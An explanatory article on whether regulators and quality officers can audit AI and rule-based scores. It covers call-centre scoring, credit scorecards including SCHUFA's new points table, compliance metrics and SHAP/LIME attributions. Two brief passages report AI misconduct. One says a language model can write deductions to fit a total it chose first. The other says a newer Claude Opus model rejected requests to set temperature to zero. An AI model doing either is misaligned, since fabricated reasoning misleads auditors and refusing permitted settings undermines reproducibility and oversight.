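# Explainable AI scores and whether regulators and quality officers can check them

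## What an auditor has to establish about a score

A score is a number that an AI system or a set of rules assigns to a person, an item or an output, and that someone then uses to make a decision. Lenders score loan applicants, benefit agencies score claimants for the risk of fraud, employers score job candidates, and software companies use one AI model to score the answers of another. The people who have to accept or reject these scores, such as regulators, judges, auditors and companies' own quality officers, mostly had no part in building the systems that produce them. The field of explainable AI tries to help them by showing how an output came about. Whether an explanation is enough to check a system depends on what checking involves.

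An itemised score is the sum of listed points or deductions, each with a stated criterion and a piece of evidence. For example, software at a bank's call centre might review each recorded call against a checklist and give one call 82 out of 100. The record would list a 10-point deduction because the agent never checked the caller's identity, and an 8-point deduction because the agent left out a disclosure that the bank has to make. Each deduction would come with a timestamp in the recording and the version number of the rule. Both are attributable deductions, because a reader can trace each to one criterion, one piece of evidence and one version of the rule.

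A second system processes the same call, labels it "compliant" and reports only "0.82". This figure is model confidence, the model's estimate of how likely its output is to be right, and it comes with no reasons. Its resemblance to the first system's 82 is coincidental and misleading, because the 82 measures how much of the checklist the call satisfied. A call with a confidence of 0.82 may have missed nothing on the checklist or may have missed the identity check.

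### Five questions

An auditor of either number has to answer five questions. The table shows how fully an outsider can answer each one using only the score and whatever record came with it.

| Question | 82, with two itemised deductions | "0.82" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is the arithmetic right? | Can check: 100 − 10 − 8 = 82 | There is no sum to check |
| Are the inputs true? | Can check, as long as the recording survives | Cannot check: the figure points to no input |
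| Did the system apply each rule correctly? | Can check the two deductions; can check the criteria the call passed only if the record lists them | Cannot check |
| Is the rule itself valid and fair? | Can criticise the rule, but its effects show only across many calls | Has no rule to criticise; effects show only across many calls |
| Is this the system actually in use? | Can check the rule version, perhaps not the software version | Cannot check |

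An auditor can check the arithmetic in a minute, but this catches few problems. A correct sum does not prove that the system reached 82 by adding, since a language model can produce a total first and then write deductions to fit it.

To check the inputs, the auditor has to go back to the recording. Software of this kind often works from a transcript, and if the speech recogniser dropped the sentence in which the agent asked for a date of birth, the 10-point deduction is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The timestamp shortens the search, but for an omission it can only mark the point by which the check should have happened, so the auditor has to listen to everything before it.

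An auditor needs some judgement to decide whether the system applied the rule correctly. For example, the caller may have entered a PIN before the agent picked up, which version 3 of the rule accepts but version 2 does not. If the version number appears beside the deduction, the auditor can look up the wording in force that day. Deductions the system should have made but didn't are harder to catch because they aren't on the list. An auditor who reviews only the listed deductions may find calls that scored too low, but will never find one that scored too high.

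A rule can pass all of these tests and still be a bad rule. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how DUO, the Dutch agency for student grants, used a rule-based risk profile to help verify grants from 2012 to 2023. The profile had three factors: type of education, age, and distance between the student's home and the parents' home. It did not include origin, yet it indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation, with refunds for more than 10,000 students. Even a flawless itemised printout of one student's risk score would not have revealed the discrimination, which became visible only when outside auditors, working with DUO's data, compared groups of students.

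An unexplained score can be audited for fairness better than the table might suggest. COMPAS scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, and its maker keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what the defendants went on to do. They found, as Verma and colleagues report, that COMPAS marked Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk at roughly twice the rate of comparable white defendants. The maker disputed the charge of bias, and the argument dragged on with the formula still secret. An auditor with thousands of "0.82" verdicts, and a human judgement on each call, could run the same kind of comparison at the call centre. The auditor could also test calibration, meaning whether about 82% of such verdicts turn out correct, but could not tell an agent why a particular call failed.

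An auditor also has to establish that the system under examination is the one that produced the score. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, fitted a simple credit model twice on real loan data, the second time with more records but the same code and cut-offs. The two versions ranked applicants almost equally well, and each gave the same answers every time it ran, but 23 of 1,937 test applications got a different decision from the second version. The cut-off for denial was 0.55, and applicant 2270's risk estimate fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which changed a denial to a referral. An auditor who has only the newer version cannot reproduce the denial, and any explanation drawn from that version will explain the referral instead. For the call centre, the auditor therefore needs the versions of the speech recogniser and the model as well as the version of the rules.

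### Explainable, transparent, auditable, assured

People often confuse explainability, transparency, auditability and assurance. Explainability is the extent to which a person can learn how an output came about. Transparency, as Verma and colleagues use the term, is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. Auditability is the extent to which an independent party can obtain the evidence needed to test claims about the system. Verma and colleagues take their definition of auditability from *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI* (Li and Goel, 2024), a review of research on AI audits. Under that definition, an auditable system "enables interested third parties to probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior" by disclosing information they can use to monitor it and find risks, biases and errors. Assurance is justified confidence,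 based on evidence and independent judgement, that a system meets stated requirements.

If the bank shows every agent the itemised list but deletes the recordings after thirty days, the score is still explainable on day 31, but the auditor can no longer test the explanation. *Can AI be Auditable?* treats explainability as an aid to auditing, and the call centre example shows why it cannot be a substitute. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), a paper on when an AI model deserves to be called explainable, similarly divides an explanation into a hypothesis about the model and evidence that the hypothesis is accurate. It counts a claim as verifiable only if there is a method, acceptable to the intended audience, for checking whether the claim is true. Without the recordings, the bank's list gives the auditor a hypothesis about the score and no evidence that it is accurate.

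Even if the vendor of the second system published its code, training data and test results, the score of 0.82 would remain as unexplained as before. A machine-learning engineer might learn much from the code, but the agent whose bonus depends on the score would learn nothing. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) argues that transparency is a relation between whoever discloses information and whoever receives it, so openness that the recipient cannot understand falls short.

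The second system can still be auditable, but the bank would have to keep the recordings and each version of the model, and let an outside team run the model on calls that human reviewers have already judged. Verma and colleagues state that a system can be open to systematic, independent evaluation whether or not it is transparent or explainable.

Auditability, though, only makes an audit possible. The bank might keep complete records that nobody examines, or auditors might examine them and find serious problems. In an extreme case described by Han, a small language model decided 32 real credit applications and reproduced every decision and every word of its records on each repetition. But it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom an earlier model had denied. No sensible auditor would have given assurance based on those records, even though they were in perfect order.

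The word "assurance" comes from accounting. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use it for an activity rather than a result. In their scheme, an audit looks at outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance also examines the processes that led to those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. Audits are one major part of it. They concede that other researchers use "audit" for much of the same work. Assurance also comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessment of the leading AI companies, defines a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". A customer of the bank can have some assurance without any transparency if an auditor they have reason to trust has examined the scoring system in confidence.

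### Who does the checking

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, calls for "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people with the expertise to do it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed, though few checkers have all three.

Regulators have the strongest powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain the documentation they need and, under specific conditions, source code. Verma and colleagues list systems that evaluate employees' performance among those the Act treats as high-risk, so a call score that feeds into agents' appraisals would probably be high-risk. They also expect developers to certify most AI systems themselves. An authority that can obtain source code still needs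 staff who can read it.

A court is independent of both sides and can order them to produce evidence, but it considers only the case before it and relies on experts for the statistics. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS but warned that a score should not be the sole basis of a decision and should come with an explanation of its limitations. The court ruled on how judges may use the score without deciding whether the score is correct.

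External auditors are supposed to be both independent and technically skilled, but they often get access only if the company under audit consents. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use hiring software to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. These audits focus on outcomes by race and gender. A similar audit at the call centre could show that the software marks down one group of agents more than another, but the auditor would have no reason to notice that the transcripts are wrong.

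Internal auditors, by contrast, can usually get the data, but they work for the organization they are auditing. Kim and colleagues identify this as a conflict of interest, and Verma and colleagues add that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and do not regard them as independent. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal audit generally assesses whether the people who validated a model were rigorous, rather than validating it again. An outside vendor may also withhold a model's code and data, even from a bank's internal auditors.

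The quality officer is closest to the work. In a regulated manufacturer, the quality unit has the authority to approve or reject products and procedures, which is more direct power over a single decision than most auditors have. At the call centre, the quality officer listens to a disputed call and restores the 10 points. This officer knows the rules and the calls thoroughly, may know little statistics, and is paid by the bank. The officer is therefore a good judge of the inputs and of how the system applied a rule, but a doubtful judge of whether the rule is fair across hundreds of agents.

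Different checkers can use different kinds of evidence. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that handles about 4.2 million transactions a day. Compliance officers and regulators need tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment. Fraud analysts want to see which features raised the alarm so that they can override it quickly. Customer service staff need a short reason to give the cardholder, but an explanation that works well for the cardholder is nearly useless to a regulator.

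Some scores fall entirely outside the Federal Reserve guidance. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes from its definition of a model, and it leaves out generative AI as too new and fast-changing. If a bank used a language model to find faults and a checklist to subtract points for them, the guidance would cover neither step, and the bank would have to rely on its own governance for both.

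### Evidence at the moment of decision

All of these people arrive after the event, sometimes months later, so what they can establish depends on what somebody chose to record at the time. Several recent papers therefore treat auditability as something to design for. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues for this in AI agents, systems that act through software tools as well as produce text. It proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from the record, nobody can decide from it whether the system complied, however many events the record holds. Suppose the bank's disclosure is compulsory only for new customers, and the call record has no field for whether the customer was new. The auditor then cannot say whether the 8-point deduction was correct.

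*Brain API* (2026), a paper on a control layer that decides which software capability should serve an agent's request, compares a decision record designed for audit with an ordinary log. The decision record contained answers to all six of the paper's audit questions. The log contained answers to only two, because it held one proposal and one verdict but not the alternatives or the grounds for choosing among them. The questions were the paper's own, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but the reason for the gap applies beyond this example.

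A determined investigator can sometimes recover part of the missing evidence later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text AI agents generate, so that an auditor with the key can work out afterwards which agent wrote which passage. With all identifying labels removed, the method still achieved 21.5 to 24.5% attribution at the level of agents, against 0 to 4.2% for the alternatives. These results fall far short of proof, and the method works only if someone planted the signals when the text was generated.

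Checking a score is harder when the model runs on a vendor's servers, because a bank can keep its own logs and still lose the system that produced them. Han ran 32 constructed financial cases through four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release matched all of the first release's decisions, and the later ones matched 29 of 32. A newer Opus model also rejected requests to set its "temperature", the control for randomness in its answers, to zero, which removed one way of repeating an old run. By contrast, Han could test the explanation for applicant 2270's denial because the original credit model had been preserved. Han reproduced the denial exactly, then altered the stated reasons one at a time, and each change turned the denial into a referral, as the explanation predicted.

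*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) argues that a system which returns a decision before storing durable evidence must disclose this openly. If a call score of 82 reaches a supervisor's screen and the server crashes before it writes the record, the bank has a score that nobody can ever break down into its components.

The usual objection to keeping these records is the overhead. Writing the record itself seems to add little delay. In tests that Nian and colleagues cite, checking each agent action against policy and writing a signed, tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Keeping old models and years of recordings of customers talking about their money is a heavier burden, and privacy restricts what a bank may collect and retain. Responsibility for the records may also be divided.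 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents and notes that responsibility for managing the risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. At the call centre, one firm may supply the speech recogniser, another may host the model, and the bank may own only the checklist. Unless their contracts settle who keeps which records before the first call, each can keep its own records faithfully and still leave the auditor unable to link them.

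## Scores that add up from itemised points

Lenders produced itemised scores long before language models were used to score phone calls. They usually use a scorecard, a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant. The lender sorts each fact into a band, such as "less than a year at the current address", looks up the fixed points for that band, and adds up the points. A clerk could do this by hand. A statistician does the harder work beforehand, deciding how many points each band should carry.

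### From odds to points

The statistician starts with past loans and counts how many borrowers repaid for each one who defaulted. If 50 repaid for every defaulter, the odds of repayment are 50 to 1. Facts about a borrower tend to multiply these odds. For example, a recent move might halve them and a long history with one bank might double them. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is why a scorecard can be a simple sum. The standard formula is:

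score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The lender fixes the two constants by choosing how many points should double the odds, and which score should correspond to which odds. The first choice gives the factor:

factor = (points that double the odds) / ln 2

Suppose the lender wants 20 points to double the odds of repayment, and 600 points to mean odds of 50 to 1. The factor is 20 / 0.6931 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.1. An applicant with 620 points then has odds of 100 to 1. An applicant with 580 has odds of 25 to 1, or about one default in every 26 loans. Another lender could put the same applicants on a scale from 0 to 10 without changing their order, so a reader can't convert a score into a risk of default without knowing how the lender scaled it.

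The points for each band come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each band raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds when the other criteria stay the same. Holding the other criteria constant prevents double counting, because people who have just moved often have new bank accounts too. If the regression gives a band a coefficient of 0.5, the band is worth 28.85 × 0.5 = 14.4 points more than a band with a coefficient of zero, which the lender rounds to 14. The lender must also spread the formula's constant across the criteria, usually so that no band has negative points.

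Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, give logistic regression as a standard example of a "white box" model, one simple enough for people to follow directly. This simplicity makes the scores somewhat crude at the edges of the bands. For example, a tenant's points change on the anniversary of moving in, even though their risk of default doesn't change overnight.

### Deductions and reason codes

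A lender using a scorecard can find what lowered an applicant's score by subtracting the points earned on each criterion from the maximum available. The criteria with the largest gaps lowered the score most. Lenders report these as "reason codes", standard phrases such as "too many recent applications", partly because some countries require them to give reasons for a refusal.

The table shows an invented applicant on an invented card with four criteria, scaled as above.

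| Criterion | Most available | Average applicant | This applicant | Gap to most available | Gap to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 220 | 210 | 220 | 0 | −10 |
| Time with bank | 150 | 125 | 110 | 40 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 145 | 140 | 115 | 30 | 25 |
| Time at address | 135 | 115 | 120 | 15 | −5 |
| **Total** | **650** | **590** | **565** | **85** | **25** |

A score of 565 corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1. Compared with the best possible applicant, this applicant lost the most points for a short time with the bank. Recent applications become the main reason when the comparison is with the average applicant, because most people score close to the maximum on them, while few have stayed with one bank for long. Time at address is not a reason in that comparison, because this applicant scores slightly above average on it.

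Both rankings are arithmetically correct. The first is more useful to someone who wants a top score, and the second to someone who wants to know why other people got the loan. But a lender who gives only one reason can change that reason by changing the reference, without changing the score. An auditor therefore has to find out which reference the lender used and whether it was the same for everyone. SHAP, a method for dividing up the output of opaque models, also requires choosing a reference.

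### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

The most prominent recent scorecard comes from SCHUFA, a private company that is Germany's largest credit agency and holds data on about 68 million people. According to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a briefing from the accounting firm PwC, SCHUFA introduced the new score on 17 March 2026. The score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points on twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first "completely transparent" credit score.

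SCHUFA publishes points for each criterion, so anyone can test the claim by scoring an invented person, such as Lena, who is 27 and has never missed a payment. She has no loans or credit card. She moved for work eight months ago. Five months ago she opened a second current account with an overdraft, and she kept her first one, which is four years old. In the past year two companies outside banking, a phone company and an online shop, asked SCHUFA about her creditworthiness, more than 28 days apart.

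Most of the points below come from SCHUFA's explanations of the criteria. The points for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining loan terms come from Jäger's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026), a consumer guide that reproduces them from SCHUFA's site.

| Criterion | Lena | Points | Most available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 | 0 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Four years | 23 | 69 | 46 |
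| Age of oldest credit card | No card | 24 | 81 | 57 |
| Time at current address | Eight months | 6 | 94 | 88 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | None | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Current-account and credit-card inquiries, past 12 months | One | 82 | 117 | 35 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | Two | 71 | 99 | 28 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | None | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | No loan | 61 | 61 | 0 |
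| Credit status | No instalment loan | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Mortgage or mortgage guarantee | None | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **680** | **999** | **319** |

In Expatica's guide to the score classes, 680 is "acceptable", which runs from 642 to 708. Lena's largest gap is for her address, followed by the missing credit card and then the missing mortgage. The mortgage's rank depends heavily on the reference. Few 27-year-olds have a mortgage, so comparing Lena with others her age would probably push it well down the list.

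The table also lets Lena work out the effect of a decision before she makes it. Suppose she applies for her first credit card and gets it. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people with no card, on the grounds that they pose no credit risk, and none to people whose first card is less than six months old. The application would also be her second banking inquiry of the year, which would cut her points for inquiries from 82 to 44. Her score would drop to 618, putting her in "sufficient", the lowest class that still has a score. This kind of explanation shows a person what to change to get a different result, and Bauer and colleagues think the European Court of Justice had it in mind in a 2025 ruling on credit scores.

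### What a regulator can recompute

With the points table and SCHUFA's stored data on Lena, a regulator can recalculate every line of her score. The regulator has to allow for the extra 30 days that SCHUFA keeps people in the lower address band, so someone who moved one year and 30 days ago still gets 6 points and moves up a band the next day. According to Huertas, SCHUFA also updates scores only at the start of each quarter, so the regulator has to use the data as they stood on that date. With many people's files, the regulator could check whether identical records always get identical points.

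The regulator can also check some of SCHUFA's general statements. SCHUFA says it halved the weight of inquiries, from 40 percent of its existing score for banks to around 20 percent of the new one. The two inquiry criteria account for at most 117 + 99 = 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6 percent, which is consistent with SCHUFA's figure for the new score.

The table is missing at least one point value. SCHUFA says an inquiry from a debt-collection company lowers the score for twelve months, but its explanation of payment defaults does not list the number of points for this. A regulator could not use the published points alone to recompute the score of someone with such an inquiry.

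Payment defaults are the largest criterion in the table, with up to 264 points. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is unpaid, and someone who has paid it off gets at least 100 of those points, so a past default can lower a score by at most 164. The three criteria that reward long histories (bank contract, credit card and address) can together lower it by 244. If no collection inquiry is on file, a person who settled a default yesterday but has full marks on everything else would score 835, which is rated "outstanding" and is 155 points higher than Lena's score.

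SCHUFA may be right that someone with twenty years at one address and one old default is a safer borrower than Lena, but the table can't show whether this is true. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by saying that, statistically, people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That explanation includes no default rates, so a reader cannot judge whether the difference in risk warrants 94 points or 20.

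A regulator cannot turn Lena's 680 into a probability of default either. SCHUFA dropped the percentages it used in its old scores for the sake of clarity, and the points table doesn't match any score to odds of repayment, such as "600 points at odds of 50 to 1". If SCHUFA built the card in the usual way, a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment, but a regulator cannot tell from the table whether that number is 20 or 80.

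The evidence that the score predicts default comes from SCHUFA and its customers. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says the new score remains highly accurate and that tests by corporate customers confirmed this. Those customers lose money when a score is wrong, so their tests deserve some weight, but outsiders would need to see the results to judge them. SCHUFA also says that 83 percent of consumers stay in the same class under the new score, while 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down. These figures measure agreement with the old score, and if that score predicted default poorly, a new score that agrees with it will too.

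A proper test would need people's scores from some past date and a record of who defaulted afterwards. The regulator could then see whether defaults fall from one class to the next, and by how much. SCHUFA appears to hold suitable data. Hesse (2026) reports in *Streit um „Schattendatenbank“* that SCHUFA keeps a separate archive of historical information and says it needs the archive partly to develop and check its scores. The privacy group NOYB calls it a "shadow database" and accuses SCHUFA of keeping data longer than the law allows. Both sides have a point, because deleting old records protects the people in them but removes the evidence for testing the score. It is unclear which regulator would run the test. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, stated in *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) that it neither supervises credit agencies nor monitors their calculation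 systems.

Lena also needs to know whether her 680 is the score a lender used. SCHUFA says that consumers and companies now see the same score. But only about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores had switched by March 2026, according to Huertas, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also runs other models, including one for mortgages (Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). SCHUFA rejected the criticism that it lacks transparency, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), which adds that companies can request additional credit data. If a bank refused Lena a mortgage, recomputing her 680 might not explain why, because the bank may have used a different score.

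### What consumers complained about

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, published in June 2026 by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints about the new score. It draws on case descriptions that local advice centres wrote between March and May. These are detailed accounts of especially striking cases. They show what kinds of problem occur, but vzbv states that they cannot show how common the problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. Many of the complaints can be checked independently against the points table.

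Several people objected to losing points for moving house. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. The table shows that a move can lower a score by up to 94 points. Another person believed that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of residence, and reported that SCHUFA would correct the entry only in return for an official certificate, which the consumer would have had to pay for.

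Others complained that they lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or provider. Lena, for example, lost 35 points for the inquiry when she opened the second account. If she had also closed the old account, and SCHUFA had stopped counting it, her oldest bank contract would be five months old and earn 3 points instead of 23. According to the vzbv study, data protection rules may prevent SCHUFA from relying indefinitely on contracts that have ended, and SCHUFA says it is working on solutions. SCHUFA defends the reward for long contracts by arguing that customers prove over time that they meet their obligations, and it advises people to choose financial products they can keep for the long term. This advice fits the table, but some people in the study complained about this pressure to arrange their lives around the score.

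A 22-year-old man said that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risk factors. According to Jäger, SCHUFA responds to such criticism by saying that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in the classes "good" or "outstanding", and that the score does not depend only on the oldest account or address. SCHUFA also says that age itself is not a criterion, but the Dutch student-grant profile discriminated by origin even though origin was not a criterion. To find out whether the score is unfair to young people, a regulator would have to compare default rates for younger and older people with the same score. If young people with 680 points default less often than older people with 680, the scorecard gives young people too few points.

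Some people complained that their scores had fallen although nothing in their finances had changed. One man had more than €300,000 in accessible funds, no debts and a score of 695. The table explains the 695, since none of the twelve criteria measures savings, but it cannot explain a fall from the old score to the new one. The old score was a percentage with no published points, so nobody outside SCHUFA can list the deductions that separate the two. People who asked SCHUFA for the reason sometimes received only general remarks about the method. To explain the fall fully, SCHUFA would have to itemise its old score as well, and consumers are still fighting over the old scores in court.

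### Section 37a

Since November 2026 Germany has had a specific law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. The vzbv study describes it as Germany's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. It sets requirements for transparency, comprehensibility and the data that scoring may use. Individuals still enforce their rights through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Parliament passed the section as part of a law that implements the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit. That directive, Bauer and colleagues explain, entitles consumers to human intervention and to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks.

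SCHUFA's points table makes the calculation much easier to understand, but it leaves open most of the questions that vzbv raised before section 37a took effect. The federation asked how to guarantee the quality and validity of the data and the models. It also asked how to keep characteristics unrelated to payment from putting people at an unfair disadvantage, which puts the complaint about moving house in legal terms. A third question was whether the section reliably covers every external credit score, and this became more pressing with the reports of a separate mortgage model. By early December the section had been in force for a few weeks at most, too short a time to show how authorities will answer these questions.

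### Points for breaking rules

Companies and public bodies also use itemised scores to measure how well they follow rules. In *Compliance as a Trust Metric*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2026) built a program that compares activity logs with formal rules, such as a rule that only a patient's own doctor may read the patient's record. They tested it on artificial hospital data, and it found every violation they had planted.

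To score compliance, the program measures how many records each broken rule's violations affected, how long they lasted, and how many types of data they involved. It converts each measurement M into a severity between 0 and 1 using the formula 1 − e^(−M/α), where α sets how quickly severity rises. It then combines the three severities in a weighted geometric mean and multiplies the result by the rule's "criticality", a number between 0 and 1, to get the rule's penalty. Finally, it adds up the penalties for all the broken rules, reduces older penalties over time, and reports 1 − tanh(total penalty), so that 1 means perfect compliance.

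The penalties add up, but the deductions from the score do not, because a final step converts the summed penalties into the score. For example, two violations of different rules might lower the score by 0.447 and 0.522 separately, but by about 0.79 together rather than 0.97. An auditor has to check the sum before this conversion, and therefore needs the penalties as well as the score.

Working through the formulas by hand also reveals a discrepancy. Wu and Konstantinidis define duration as the time between the first and last violation of a rule, which is zero if there was only one. A zero duration makes the geometric mean zero, so a single violation should carry no penalty, however serious. Yet their test case with one violation, which they describe as lasting one day, scored 0.553. The software presumably applies a minimum duration that the published definition omits. An auditor who had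 only the formula would get a different score than the program does.

Whoever configures the program chooses the criticality of each rule, the weights and the values of α. In the tests, unauthorised access to 50 records scored 0.364, while a missed legal deadline for erasing data scored 0.478 and so counted as less serious. Wu and Konstantinidis note that an organisation could give criticality more weight and make the missed deadline the most serious case. They present this as a useful feature, which it may be for an internal dashboard. Later defaults can prove SCHUFA's weights wrong, because those weights are predictions about who will default, but no later event can prove that reading 50 records without permission is worse than missing a deadline. An auditor of a compliance score therefore has to find out who chose the weights and whether that person works for the organisation being scored.

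## Attributions calculated for opaque models

A scorecard's points are set before anyone applies for a loan, but many newer credit models have no points. XGBoost, for example, adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. One tree may combine an applicant's missed payments, income and card balance, so no part of the sum belongs to a single criterion. A lender that still has to give reasons can calculate them afterwards with a feature attribution method, which divides the model's output among its inputs. The two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, both produce a list that looks much like the deductions on a scorecard.

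### How SHAP divides an output

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing revenue among players who earned it together. The inputs take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the revenue. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the formula for the share φᵢ of input i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

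N is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. The term f(S) is the output when the model receives only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The factorials weight each group so that the result equals the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from two facts, a missed payment and a nearly full credit card. The risk is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with the missed payment alone, 0.2 with the full card alone, and 0.8 with both. Two inputs can join in only two orders:

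| Order | Missed payment adds | Full card adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment joins first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Full card joins first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| **Average (the attribution)** | **0.4** | **0.3** |

The attributions add up to 0.7, which is exactly the difference between 0.8 and 0.1. The Shapley formula guarantees this for any model.

Without the missed payment, the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but an auditor who reads the attribution of 0.4 as "points lost" would expect it to fall only to 0.4. Without the full card, it falls to 0.3, although the attribution suggests 0.5. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.35, fixing either problem would have reversed the refusal, but the auditor would conclude that the applicant had to fix both.

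The mismatch arises because the two problems together add 0.4 more risk than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula assigns half of this extra risk to each. Cancelling a 10-point deduction on a scorecard always returns 10 points, but a SHAP value is a fair share of a total, so correcting the problem behind it can change the result by more or less than that share. To find out how much the missed payment added to this applicant's risk, the auditor has to change that input and run the model again, as Han did with applicant 2270's denial.

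### How LIME fits a line

LIME creates thousands of altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most similar to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe roughly how the output changes near this applicant rather than dividing up the output, so they don't have to add up to any particular total.

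SHAP and LIME use different units. In the experiments in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), a SHAP value was an amount of probability, while a LIME coefficient was a slope. A 0.4 from SHAP therefore does not mean the same as a 0.4 from LIME.

### Different lists from the same model

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a background dataset of other people. The attribution then measures how the applicant differs from those people. The choice of reference changed the main reason on the scorecard, and it can matter even more here. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) includes a small example with two groups of people. Comparing a person with everyone instead of with the person's own group moved almost all of the attribution from one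 input to the other. American rules let a lender compare a refused applicant either with people who barely passed or with the average applicant, so two lenders with identical models can lawfully give different reasons.

When inputs are correlated, SHAP scores also depend on how the missing inputs are filled in. Suppose a model uses only the number of payments that were 30 days late, and a second input, the number that were 60 days late, always rises and falls with it. The model's output is 0.8 for this applicant and 0.1 on average. If SHAP fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, the 30-day count gets the full 0.7 and the 60-day count gets nothing. If SHAP fills them in based on the known inputs, either count is enough to predict 0.8, and each gets 0.35.

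The independent version correctly shows that the model never uses the 60-day count, but it does so by running the model on impossible cases, such as someone who was 60 days late without ever being 30 days late. The other version avoids impossible cases but assigns importance to an input that has no effect on the model's output. Researchers cited by Patel argue that the two versions address different questions and that neither is always right. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden input needs the independent version, and has to know which version the lender ran.

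KernelSHAP and LIME also give slightly different scores when run again with a different random seed. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, tests a random sample of input groups, because 12 inputs already form 4,096 possible groups and hundreds of inputs form too many to test them all. LIME generates its altered copies at random.

Patel measured this variation by training a model to predict from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, freezing it, and explaining its output for the same 120 people several times. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than KernelSHAP. Patel then made six versions of the data by replacing people's exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age bands, each drawn in two ways. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its random variation in all six versions, while LIME's did so in only two.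 Depending on the version, between 45 and 94 percent of people had a large change in their SHAP attribution although the model still put them in the same income class.

The order of the inputs barely changed, however, and the top three typically stayed the same, which is reassuring for a lender who reports only the main reasons. Patel also points out that the bands changed the values the model received as well as the SHAP explanations. In one version, everyone under about 41 counted as 29.

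Hwang and colleagues had found larger changes. For one person in their census data, grouping ages into 12 bands cut the attribution for age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth, without changing the prediction. Merging white and Black people into one category could reduce the importance of race almost to zero. Patel's figures are for typical people, while these show how large the change can be for some individuals. A lender who changes the age bands for ordinary purposes will probably report the same main reasons as before, but one who wants to hide the role of age has a good chance of finding bands that do so.

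### Early tests of the methods

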